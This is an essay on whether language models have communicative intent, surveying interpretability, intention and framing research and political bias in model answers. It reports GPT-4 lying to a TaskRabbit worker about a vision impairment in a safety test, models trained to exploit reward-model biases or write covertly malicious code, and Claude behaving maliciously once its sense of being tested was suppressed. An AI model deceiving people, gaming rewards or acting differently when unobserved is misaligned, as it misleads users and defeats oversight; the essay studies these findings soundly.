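I expect people to disagree about this case, because a speaker can refer to someone while describing them wrongly. Lucy was talking about Peano even though her only belief about him was really true of Gödel. If the friend explained that she had meant Barras, many listeners would say she had been talking about him and had got his life wrong. GPT-4's case may be simpler. Texts about Robespierre presumably led it to produce the description, and this causal connection could determine what "Marion Starlight" refers to without any intention. Stone and Stojnić's general view allows for this, since they hold that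 the reference of a new name depends partly on the circumstances that prompted it.

### What the words mean and what the answer conveys

Suppose ChatGPT had read one of Guinzburg's essays and replied only that the spelling was excellent. If its words have their ordinary meanings, its reply is a sentence about spelling. Whether it has also conveyed that the essay is bad is a separate question. In Grice's example of the reference letter, the reader inferred the teacher's low opinion of the student from what the teacher knew and was willing to let him think.

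Conventions, word functions, chains of reference and grammar give ChatGPT's sentence only its linguistic meaning, not a speaker who is holding back a criticism. Grindrod explicitly sets implicature aside, and Green does not expect models to settle even the whole literal content of a sentence. For example, "The metal is not warm enough" expresses a different claim for someone keeping a plate of food warm than for a blacksmith, and Green thinks that a chatbot's users can fill in such details themselves. The photocopier comparison accounts for implicature only where a model reproduces a passage whose author had implied something. Even if GPT-4 intended to refer to Robespierre, it would need a further intention to hint at anything about him.

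Designers' intentions could produce implicature in a limited way. A company might train its chatbot to praise the spelling whenever an essay was poor, expecting writers to take the hint. The company would then convey something through the chatbot, though it would have no opinion of Guinzburg's essay itself. Without such a policy, the designers imply nothing by what the chatbot leaves out.

Of these proposals, only Cappelen and Dever's straightforwardly allows a chatbot to imply things of its own. If ChatGPT has beliefs and intentions like ours, Guinzburg can reason about its reply as she would about an editor's. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, she can do so only as part of the pretence that makes the reply seem meaningful.

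She might learn something from the reply even if nobody implied anything. If ChatGPT tended to mention spelling only when it had rated the rest of an essay poorly, the reply would be a natural sign of a poor essay, just as spots are a natural sign of measles.

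## The search for intentions inside language models, 2023–2026

A chatbot that praises only an essay's spelling may be holding back a criticism. Whether it is depends partly on what happens inside it before it answers, so theories of word meaning cannot settle the question. Researchers have recently found better ways to read and alter a model's internal states, and some now describe what they find as plans or intentions.

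An early and much-discussed test, done without such tools, appeared in OpenAI's March 2023 account of GPT-4's risks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, ran the test. GPT-4 needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out, and it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

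This looks like communicative intent, since even a liar, who hides her aim of deceiving, relies on her hearer to recognise that she wants him to believe what she says. But GPT-4's reasoning was also text the model generated, and it may have followed a pattern from fiction, where robots that pass for human are familiar characters. The reasoning probably influenced the message, since the model processed it before continuing. It doesn't show whether anything in the network functioned as an intention, let alone an intention for the worker to recognise something.

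### What an intention has to do

In his paper *Intention-like representations in language models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams, who proposed with Tim Bayne that chatbots make proto-assertions, compares two kinds of internal state with human intentions. He looks for five features, and relies heavily on the American philosopher Michael Bratman for the last two. He explains the paper in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's episode *Iwan Williams*, where he gives an example of how a belief and an intention about the same thing call for different responses. Someone who believes there is beer in her fridge should give up the belief if the fridge is empty, whereas someone who intends there to be beer in it should go to the shop.

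Intentions direct behaviour rather than describe the world. They can concern the distant future, such as a person's retirement, and can be abstract, since someone may intend to get a well-paid job without deciding which one. They also involve commitment. A person can want both to eat a cake and to lose weight, but forming an intention means choosing between them, and she then keeps to that choice unless she has a reason to reconsider. Intentions also shape further planning. Someone who intends to spend a week in Denmark has to buy a ticket at some point, and can't also plan to spend that week in Thailand.

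In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Zina Ward (2026) distinguishes states that represent a goal from states that only produce behaviour, which she calls triggers. The heart's contractions reliably send oxygen round the body, she points out, but nobody would say that they tell the blood to deliver it. In her view, a state represents an outcome only if it can help bring about that outcome through different kinds of behaviour. A state that simply made a model write "rabbit" whenever it was active would therefore be a trigger.

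Another approach starts from an agent's reasons. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, say that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some alternative action just as good for the agent. In a simplified form, an agent that does *a* intends the outcome *o* if, for some alternative *b*,

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | b, with o guaranteed]

where U measures how good things are for the agent and E is the expected value. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be at least as good for him, so he intends to get the money. Guaranteeing the destruction of Alice's car would not give him the money, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

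The full definition also covers people who act for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and no single reason would have been enough. Under the definition, she intends the smallest set of outcomes that would make not giving just as good if she got them anyway. That set includes all three of her reasons but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

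Nobody can look up a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. An observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice when circumstances change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They grant that the behavioural version can attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat could count, for instance, because it stops heating a room that is already warm.

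### When an intention concerns an audience

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew an aspirin if he wasn't allergic. Ward and colleagues took this change in advice as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get medical help.

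In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long, yellow fruit and invited the user to guess. If the user mentioned a banana first, it agreed that it was a good choice. If the user suggested an apple, it went back to hinting at bananas. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation towards monkeys first.

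These tests concern effects on an audience, which a plan to finish a rhyme does not. But communicative intent also requires the speaker to intend that the audience recognise her aim. Ward and colleagues' definition can accommodate this requirement, because it counts the necessary steps towards a goal as intended too. A robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans. If GPT-4's advice works by getting the user to see that it is urging him to call for help, the steps are

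message → user recognises the aim → user calls for help

Ward and colleagues' tests varied whether help was coming and whether the user had said "banana", but not whether the user recognised what GPT-4 was trying to do.

Even the simpler results can be interpreted in more than one way. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized that the instructions were for C-4 until the user named it. Alternatively, the mention of C-4 may have led GPT-4 to give avoiding harm more weight relative to being helpful. Choosing between these explanations would require looking inside the model.

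### Planning a rhyme

One of Williams's two candidates is what Eric Todd and colleagues call a function vector. If a prompt lists "rich, poor, young, old" and then gives "up", a model will usually continue with "down". Todd and colleagues found an internal state that carries the task of giving opposites. When they copied it into the model as it processed the word "common", with no examples, the model produced "rare". The state directs what the model writes and is fairly abstract, since it leads to different words in different contexts. By Zina Ward's standard, it looks more like a representation of a task than a trigger for a word.

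The other candidate comes from research that Anthropic published in 2025. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that a state associated with "rabbit" was present before Claude began the second line, not only when it reached the end and needed a rhyme. This state made "rabbit" more likely at the end and also influenced the words leading up to it.

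Williams thinks the finding is fairly strong evidence of planning, contrary to the claim that a model which writes one token at a time cannot look ahead. A state for ending on the right sound seems to activate states for several suitable words, much as a person who has chosen a goal considers ways to reach it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that the states Williams discusses can concern words at least ten tokens away, which is short compared with many human plans but long enough to shape a sentence.

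Williams finds much less evidence of commitment. States for other rhymes, such as "habit", were active alongside the one for "rabbit" and also influenced the line. Because the model picks each word partly at random, a second attempt might end differently. Similarly, a model playing twenty questions may not have settled on an object.

Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second plan available and let it affect how they carry out the first. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks keeping an alternative open rules out commitment. But a person with a fallback still has a main plan and normally switches only when something goes wrong. Claude, however, could end up with "habit" just because of a random draw.

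Williams also questions whether these states have the function of directing behaviour. During pretraining, a base model predicts text but doesn't write any. Claude's "rabbit" state may therefore have developed because it helps to predict how other people's poems end, and may influence Claude's own poems only as a side effect. Post-training could change this, since it rewards a model for responses it has written. The problem arises only for theories that define a state's function by its history, such as Millikan's. Whatever its history, the state's goal is to end a line with a particular word, and a poet can have that goal even when writing in a diary she expects no one to read.

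### Accepting a word as intended

People often notice a slip of the tongue because the word they hear themselves say is not the one they meant. Anthropic's 2025 study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* looked for something similar in nine Claude models. For each of 50 words, the researchers recorded a model's internal state when they asked it to talk about the word, then subtracted its average state for other words. This gave them a pattern of activity for the word, which they could then add to the model's internal states in a different conversation.

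In the most relevant experiment, researchers showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. They then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. Models typically called the word an accident. When the researchers added the pattern for "bread" to the model's states before the inserted word, the model was more likely to say that it had meant it. Adding the pattern after the word had no similar effect. The researchers repeated this with 50 sentence-word pairs and found the largest effect in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

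This suggests that a model's answer depends in part on a record of its earlier states, and not only on whether the word seems to fit. The record lasts into the next turn of the conversation and affects the model's answer there, which is some evidence of persistence. But the record could be only the model's earlier prediction of the next word. The study calls these predictions "intentions" when the model is writing as the assistant. Saying "bread" after predicting it as the next word involves very little planning, and the experiment did not test whether the word served any further aim.

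Models that accepted the inserted word also made up reasons why it had come to mind. So a model's claim to have meant a word can depend on a real internal state even when its explanation is invented. Asking a model what it was trying to convey is therefore a poor way to find out. Piwek suggested something similar about people when he called the intentions they report rationalisations.

The study also tested whether a model can keep something in mind without writing about it, as a model with an intention must often do until it is time to act. The researchers asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about, for example, aquariums. The pattern for "aquariums" was stronger than when the researchers told the models not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the pattern had faded by the final stage of processing, so it had no real effect on the words they wrote. However, these abilities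 are unreliable. When the researchers asked Opus 4.1 directly whether it noticed a planted thought, it detected and named it only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings.

### Words a model has in mind but does not write

A 2026 study of Claude models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, provides a way to look for unspoken thoughts without planting them. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates the network's internal state for every token. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change in that state would affect the final state at the same token or a later one, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

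J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the state at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final state at the same or a later token t′. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ gives a ranking of words that the state generally makes the model more likely to write, even if the model is about to write something else.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, for instance, the ranking included "halfway" and "done" as it counted, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. When they suppressed this kind of state, Claude could still write fluently but struggled to do more complex reasoning without writing it out. They compare the states to the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a shared store of information that many processes can use. The states are better evidence of coordination than the rhyme because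 they support many different tasks.

Some of the words the researchers found are about dealings with other people. In safety tests, "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared even when Claude's text did not mention such a strategy. The researchers also examined two models deliberately trained to misbehave. In one, trained to exploit the biases of the programs that score a model's answers, they found "reward" and "bias". In the other, which tended to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick".

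The last example comes close to an intention towards an audience, since tricking requires someone to trick. But a single word does not show who is tricking whom. The method also picks up Claude's suspicion that a search result contains hidden instructions, and there the word "trick" could be a warning. The researchers acknowledge that the method gives only an approximate picture and, in its basic form, misses concepts that take more than one token to express. They did show that some of the states affect behaviour. When Claude seemed to have recognised a situation as a test, removing states such as "fake" and "fictional" could bring out malicious behaviour it had not otherwise shown.

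Trickery also differs from communicative intent in a more basic way. A model that hides a flaw in a program can succeed only if the user does *not* notice what it is doing, like Grice's man with the handkerchief. Safety researchers have good reason to look for hidden aims, but finding one would be evidence of the kind of intention that Grice contrasted with meaning something.

The last experiment in the study is more relevant to open communication. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even in uninterrupted conversations. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared among its unspoken thoughts, and removing the corresponding states largely undid the improvement. So the states a model uses to explain itself can also guide what it does. That is part of what sincerity requires, although here the researchers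 had trained the model to give the explanation.

### Recognising what a user wants

Kwon's July 2026 paper, *They Infer What You Meant*, examined communicative intent itself, but the user's rather than the model's. Someone who shares a birdhouse she has built may want congratulations or criticism. Kwon wrote pairs of messages with the same ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one, the sender began by saying that she was proud of it, and in the other she began by asking for blunt criticism. Kwon used 60 objects and eight ways of expressing each wish.

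Kwon then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell the two wishes apart from a model's internal state just before it replied. The probe was right every time on messages whose opening words it had not seen in training. This held in all six models tested, which came from four families and had at most 14 billion weights. A classifier that used only which words the messages contained did no better than chance. The probe worked nearly as well on the two base models Kwon tried, so the difference it detects does not come from post-training.

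In a harder version, the sender never said what she wanted. She mentioned, for example, that the object was a present for her mother or that it was going into her portfolio. The probe was still right 87% to 95% of the time, though in this version a classifier given only the words was right 65% of the time. These results support Andreas's claim that models infer the intentions of whoever wrote the text.

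Andreas also claimed that such representations influence what a model writes, but the results on this were less uniform. When the sender wanted only recognition, three models withheld unrequested feedback 57% to 65% of the time, while the other three did so 82% to 93% of the time. In one of the weaker models, an explicit instruction about the sender's wishes raised the rate from 65% to 93%, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

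Kwon could also make the three weaker models hold back feedback 85% to 98% of the time by altering their internal states in a direction closely related to the one the probe used. But the same change made them withhold criticism from people who had asked for it. In the two Qwen models, the share of these people who got feedback fell from about 80% to about 10%. Kwon argues from the geometry of the internal states that the change does not simply turn feedback off. Even so, it overrides plain requests, so it does not reliably make a model respect what the user wants. The evidence that models represent the user's wishes is stronger than the evidence about how those wishes affect the reply.

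All this concerns recognizing what a speaker wants. A model can represent a user's wish to be congratulated without intending to congratulate her.

Still, the result is relevant to the speaker's side, because a speaker who intends her audience to recognise her intention has to represent what they think she is doing. Tiehen argued that models cannot have intentions about other minds, because statistical training gives them no concept of a mind. Kwon's probe shows that models track something closely connected with what a person wants, but it doesn't show that they represent it as a state of the person's mind, or that they represent what the person thinks the models want.

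### Whether internal evidence is enough

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) asked whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They examined whether models have internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act on those states. They concluded that models have robust representations and that existing arguments against this fail. They left open whether models have robust dispositions to act, and called the overall evidence for a mind inconclusive. An intention requires both a representation of a goal and a disposition to act on it. Agents that work for hours have since given researchers much more behaviour to examine, but most of the experiments on internal states described above involved replies of a sentence or two.

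Friedman and Duede think researchers have relied too heavily on looking inside models. Researchers usually list the features of a belief or an intention and search for an internal state that has them. Friedman and Duede argue that this method is too fragile because a state can appear to match in the cases a researcher has chosen and fail to match in others. For example, one probe seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true, but it stopped working when other researchers gave it negated statements. Similarly, a lawyer may accept a client's story for a trial without believing it. To tell whether she believes it, one has to see what she does when the stakes or the setting change.

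They draw a comparison with biology. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field, and they adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Scientists first studied this response using signals that covered the whole fish. When they later watched the fish catch prey, they learned that prey produces narrow signals, while broad signals mostly have to do with communication. Testing with narrow signals then led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

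Friedman and Duede recommend observing models across many kinds of conversation, varying the instructions, the prompts, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation a model retains. This approach seems particularly appropriate for studying communicative intent, because what a speaker intends to convey should change with what her audience knows. The introspection study used only one or a few forms of prompt for each experiment, and according to the paper, the results probably depend on which forms were chosen.

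But varying the conversation did not settle what GPT-4 was doing when it translated the instructions for C-4. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness* argues that behaviour alone can't reliably show whether an agent is pursuing a goal. The researchers had an open-weight model move through simple grid mazes, and combined its moves with evidence from its internal states about where it took things to be and what it planned to do next. No comparable study covered here has examined what a model takes its reader to think.

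### Testing for the intention to be recognised

Such a study could adapt Grice's contrast between the photograph and the drawing by giving an agent a choice between showing someone the evidence and telling her about it. For example, an agent that has found an error in a user's accounts could either write to her about it or highlight the figures in the file she is about to open. In some trials, the researchers would tell the agent that the user understands its messages as attempts to tell her something, and in others that she takes them for automatic filler. If the agent writes to her in the first case but highlights the figures in the second, its choice seems to depend on whether she will recognize its purpose.

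This would apply Ward and colleagues' method to the step they left out. Researchers could then look for an internal state that tracks whether the user will see what the agent is trying to do, and check whether altering that state changes the agent's choice. If they skipped this internal test, Tiehen could say that the agent had only learned what people usually write about ignored messages. They would still need Ward and colleagues' method, because a probe alone might pick up the topic of being ignored, with no connection to anything the agent was trying to achieve.

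Even after a positive result, Gubelmann would deny that the agent had any intentions, because it is not an organism. A negative result would be hard to interpret. Millikan holds that people rarely think about each other's intentions in ordinary conversation, so the researchers would need to give people the same choice before concluding that the agent lacked something human speakers have.

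## Framing and emphasis in human speech and in model answers, 1981–2026

Readers of a chatbot's answer see only the finished text. That text words the facts in a particular way and gives some points more room than others, whether or not anything in the model intended this. Psychologists have studied wording choices in human speech for more than forty years, and much of what they have learned is about how audiences interpret those choices.

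### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes to combat a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600 people in the United States. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first.

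Another group, of 155 people, read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme, although letting 400 of 600 people die is the same as saving 200.

Tversky and Kahneman found similar reversals among university teachers and doctors. To explain this, they proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain but accept them when they stand to lose. Outcomes look like gains when they are described as lives saved and like losses when they are described as deaths. In their view, a rational person's preference should not reverse when the wording changes, just as the taller of two mountains should not look shorter from a different place.

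### What a choice of words tells a listener

That standard treats the two descriptions as equivalent because each is true whenever the other is. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006) argued that this is the wrong kind of equivalence, and that two descriptions are equivalent in the relevant sense only if a listener can learn nothing useful from the speaker's choice between them. As they explain in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, a participant in an experiment learns a fact only because somebody put it to her in certain words, and people don't choose their words at random.

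McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson had found evidence of this in 2003. In pencil-and-paper studies about cups of water and medical treatments, people tended to mention whichever quantity was higher than expected. For example, they were more likely to mention a treatment's mortality rate if it was unusually high. Other participants could infer the speaker's point of comparison from the description.

Sher and McKenzie repeated the result with real objects. They had people roll a die with black and white sides six times and report the outcome. When each colour had come up three times, 83% of the people whose die had only one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. In another experiment, Sher and McKenzie asked people with one full glass and one empty glass to pour water from one to the other and then set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty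 cup". The participants set down the glass that had started out full more often when asked for a half-empty one than when asked for a half-full one. Their answers to a later questionnaire suggested that they had no idea the experiment was about wording.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how much such a choice can tell a listener. Suppose speakers call a glass "half empty" 70% of the time if it was full before and 30% of the time if it was not. A listener who knows nothing about the glass's past starts with even odds. When she hears "half empty", she should conclude that

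P(full before | "half empty") = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7

If she hears "half full" instead, the probability drops to 30%. These percentages are invented, but the calculation for the die gives almost the same result. Someone who starts at even odds and hears that black came up three times out of six should be about 70% confident that black was the rarer colour on the die (0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36)).

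The speaker doesn't have to intend any of this. Sher and McKenzie note that the influences on a speaker's wording can be more or less deliberate and conscious. A person who says "half empty" without thinking still gives her listener a clue about the glass, whereas the writer of Grice's reference letter wanted his reader to notice what he had left out.

It is less clear that information of this kind explains the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full description of both programmes, covering lives saved and lives lost, then asked them which they preferred and had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain outcome, 81% described it in terms of people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So if a committee member initially thinks the speaker is equally likely to favour either programme, hearing that 200 people "will be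 saved" should raise the chance that the speaker favours the certain one to about 63%. This hint of a recommendation seems rather weak to account for a fall from 72% to 22% in support for that programme. The participants also tended to describe the gamble in terms of both saving and dying, whatever they preferred, while Tversky and Kahneman had used one or the other throughout. Sher and McKenzie call these results preliminary, and in an encyclopedia entry, *Framing Effects*, they leave open whether the disease problem violates any standard of rationality.

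Listeners don't always accept what they infer from a speaker's wording. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which states that the two are equal but treats boys as the standard. In their first experiment, 597 people read a short report that used either this order or the reverse, then had to choose whether girls or boys were naturally more skilled. Most people later pointed to one of these sentences as having influenced them, and their answers differed less between the two orders than other people's did. In this group, 51% chose boys after reading that girls were as good as boys, and 29% did after reading the reverse. Among the others, the figures were 77% and 35%.

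Holmes and colleagues also tested how well people could tell what a journalist believed from the order in which he mentioned two groups. Those who were better at this were more likely to be swayed by the report, which suggests that the order affects people through what they infer from it. The second experiment included groups with no reputation for mathematics, such as Montanans and Wyomingites. In that experiment, people who had noticed the influence of the sentences were no better at resisting it, apparently because they had no stereotype to object to.

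In a 2024 review, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues treat framing as a natural and unavoidable feature of human communication, and framing effects as a sensible response to messages that carry different information. That is reassuring about how people respond to other people, because they have had a lifetime to learn how speakers choose their words, but they have had only a few years to learn how chatbots do.

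### When the writer is a model

The listener's calculation works only if she has the right percentages for the speaker. Suppose a model calls the glass "half empty" half the time, whatever happened before. Then

P(full before | "half empty") = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

and she has learned nothing. If she treats the model as a human speaker, she will still use 70% and 30%, and will end up 70% confident that the glass was full. Her reasoning would have been sound with a person.

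Inferring the glass's past from the wording may also be sound when a model wrote the words. Models learn from text in which people chose their words in the ways Sher and McKenzie describe, so a model with information about the glass's past may well write "half empty" more often when the glass had been full. The reader could then rely on the wording as a natural sign, even if the model intended nothing by it.

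Researchers could find out by giving models the speaker's side of these experiments. In one of them, Sher and McKenzie described a research team as either brilliant or hopeless, but with the same rate of successful projects. People were much more likely to give the success rate instead of the failure rate when the team was described as brilliant. A model that did the same would convey information about the team through its choice of words. None of the studies of models described below varies the facts in this way while keeping the literal content the same. Most vary the question instead, and their results suggest another problem for the reader. If she asks why the glass is half empty and the model repeats her phrase, the wording reflects her question, so she can't learn anything about the glass from it.

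### Answers that follow the question

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested how far a model's political position depends on the wording of a user's question. They gave ten models questions on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each question had two versions that differed only in contested terms. One version might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants". The models answered some questions by choosing from five options and others in their own words, and the researchers placed all the answers on a five-point scale.

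The answers moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used, by an average of 0.74 points between the two versions. The seven open-weight models changed sides in 16.9% of the pairs when the terms changed. The three closed models moved in the same direction but changed sides in only 4.2% of pairs.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested loaded premises. One question about immigration might begin from the pressure on public services, and another from migrants' contribution to economic growth. The average difference was 1.14 points, which is larger than the result for contested terms but harder to interpret, because the two versions were separate questions rather than rewordings of one. In the multiple-choice form, the models had to say how far they agreed with each statement, and someone can consistently believe both that immigration strains public services and that it helps the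 economy. As Macmillan-Scott and colleagues recognise, a model that agreed with both would add to the average difference without having changed its position on any policy.

"Illegal immigrants" isn't a neutral substitute for "undocumented migrants", because it implies a judgement. A considerate person might still adopt a questioner's vocabulary to avoid an argument about words. Changing one's position on the policy to match is harder to justify, because a user who asks whether a policy is a good idea presumably wants an answer that doesn't depend on what she calls the people it affects.

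In a third part of the study, the questions stayed the same but the prompt included a short biography of the user. When the biography described the user as liberal or conservative, the models' answers shifted in that direction. A stated ideology had much more effect than race, gender, age or education. This fits Kwon's evidence that models represent what a user wants, but it also means that answers to political questions may partly repeat the user's own opinion.

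### How much room each argument gets

In 2023 and 2024, researchers mostly tested models for political leanings by having them fill in questionnaires written for people, such as the Political Compass test. Shangbin Feng and colleagues, and later Paul Röttger and colleagues, found that models tended to land in the test's libertarian-left quadrant. Röttger and colleagues also showed that the results changed with how the questions were asked, and recommended studying what models write instead. A questionnaire can't detect an answer that mentions both sides but gives one of them a paragraph and the other half a sentence.

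In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) developed a way to measure "argument salience", which is how an answer distributes emphasis among the arguments it raises. As a reference, they used an existing collection of 243 arguments on 28 topics, such as abolishing capital punishment, in which a professional debater had summarised up to seven main points on each side. They asked eight models a plain question about each topic, with limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words, or with no limit. Each model answered each question five times at each length, which produced 6,645 answers after refusals.

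Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then recorded whether each answer asserted each listed argument, mentioned it only to dismiss it, or left it out. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used these records to measure emphasis in three ways. Coverage is the share of the listed arguments that an answer asserts. Priority depends on which arguments a model still includes when it has very little space. An argument gets the highest priority if the model asserts it in at least half of its answers at each of the four shortest lengths.

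Elaboration is the share of an answer's words that it spends on an argument. For an argument a, this is

λ(a) = S(a) / W

where W is the length of the answer in words and S(a) is the number of words about a. If a phrase makes two points at once, each gets half of its words. Suppose a 200-word answer on capital punishment spends 40 words on the risk of executing innocent people, plus a six-word phrase that makes this point together with one about cost. Then S(a) is 43, and the argument takes up 21.5% of the answer. Hedges such as "some argue" and connecting words don't count.

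To give the results a political direction, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan marked the sides of most topics as libertarian or authoritarian, or as left or right. A model's "tilt" is positive if it favours libertarian or left-wing arguments. The list contains slightly more of these, so a model that treated every argument alike would score 0.040 on the social axis and 0.063 on the economic one. The average scores were well above this:

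| Measure | Social tilt | Economic tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Treating all arguments alike | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Priority, average of eight models | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Elaboration, average of eight models | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Every model tilted libertarian and left-wing on both of these measures. Coverage tilted the same way, except that Grok 4 was slightly below the baseline on economic topics. Answers opened with a libertarian argument 62.5% of the time and a left-wing one 57.3% of the time. Answers that opened with an authoritarian argument did so in order to dismiss it 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for libertarian openings.

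Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan don't treat the scores as absolute amounts of bias, and only nine of the topics had an economic side. They also measured how much emphasis an argument received, not whether it deserved it. A good answer might well spend more words on the stronger side of a question. Still, the libertarian and left-wing side is unlikely to have the better arguments on nearly every topic a debating collection happens to include, and a reader who thinks it does should at least recognize that as an assumption.

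Every answer includes some arguments and leaves out others. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the listed arguments on average. A user who asks for 50 words can attribute an omission to lack of space. If she sets no limit and gets about 400 words, as she would from several of these models, she has more reason to wonder why an argument is missing. If a well-informed friend had left it out, she might infer that the friend thought little of it. To interpret a model's omission, she needs to know how often the model includes that argument when other people ask, but she has usually seen only one answer.

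### The same request in sixteen languages

Most of these studies used English, but Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 74,000 passages in 16 languages on 14 topics, including gender, immigration and AI regulation. For each combination of model, language and topic, they requested ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten that took neither side. They then trained a simple classifier to separate the arguments for from the arguments against, and used it to place the neutral passages on a line between the two sides. A model's neutral point is therefore measured relative to its own arguments for each side. This avoids imposing an American idea of left and right on the other languages, but it can't show which way a model leans in absolute terms.

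Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, and the choice of model for 12%. No language was consistently more conservative than another, because two languages that differed on one topic often moved closer together or switched order on the next. The models followed similar patterns, and the average of the other ten predicted fairly well how any one model's neutral point would move (a correlation of 0.61).

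The systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% occurred between passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language. Each of the ten neutral passages came from a slightly different prompt, and most of this variation remained when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' choice of words. Small changes in a request thus had a larger effect than switching language. Wording could also have affected the comparison of languages, because every model received the same translated phrases and an odd translation could have shifted all their answers together.

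### Elections

Before the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026) gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and social media captions, on each of 107 political proposals. They asked for neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions of each text, which produced 148,302 responses. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each response from strongly for the proposal (+2) to strongly against it (−2).

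The researchers compared the neutral versions with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences were not statistically significant. In Chalmers University of Technology's announcement, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma said that the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics and that one can't say they support any party.

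The scoring makes this result less informative than it sounds. The parties' positions were coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never as 0. A balanced text scores 0, so it comes closest to the party with the mildest opinions, whatever they are. ChatGPT's underlying model, GPT, wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, so its distance from a party must depend largely on how often that party chose "agree" over "completely agree".

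The wording of the neutral requests was also a problem. The example that Bruinsma and colleagues give of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro. A writer who follows that instruction will argue for the euro. None of the models wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals in the neutral version, and some of their scores are hard to explain as political opinions:

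| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

The other five models supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, to almost the same degree, although Bruinsma and colleagues describe these as opposing proposals. Most likely, the models tended to argue for whatever the prompt proposed. Grok's scores are more informative because it received the same prompts but still opposed the third gender and strongly supported the repeal. It also supported strict proposals on migration and crime more than the others did. The study is therefore better evidence of how the models differ than of any model's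 own position.

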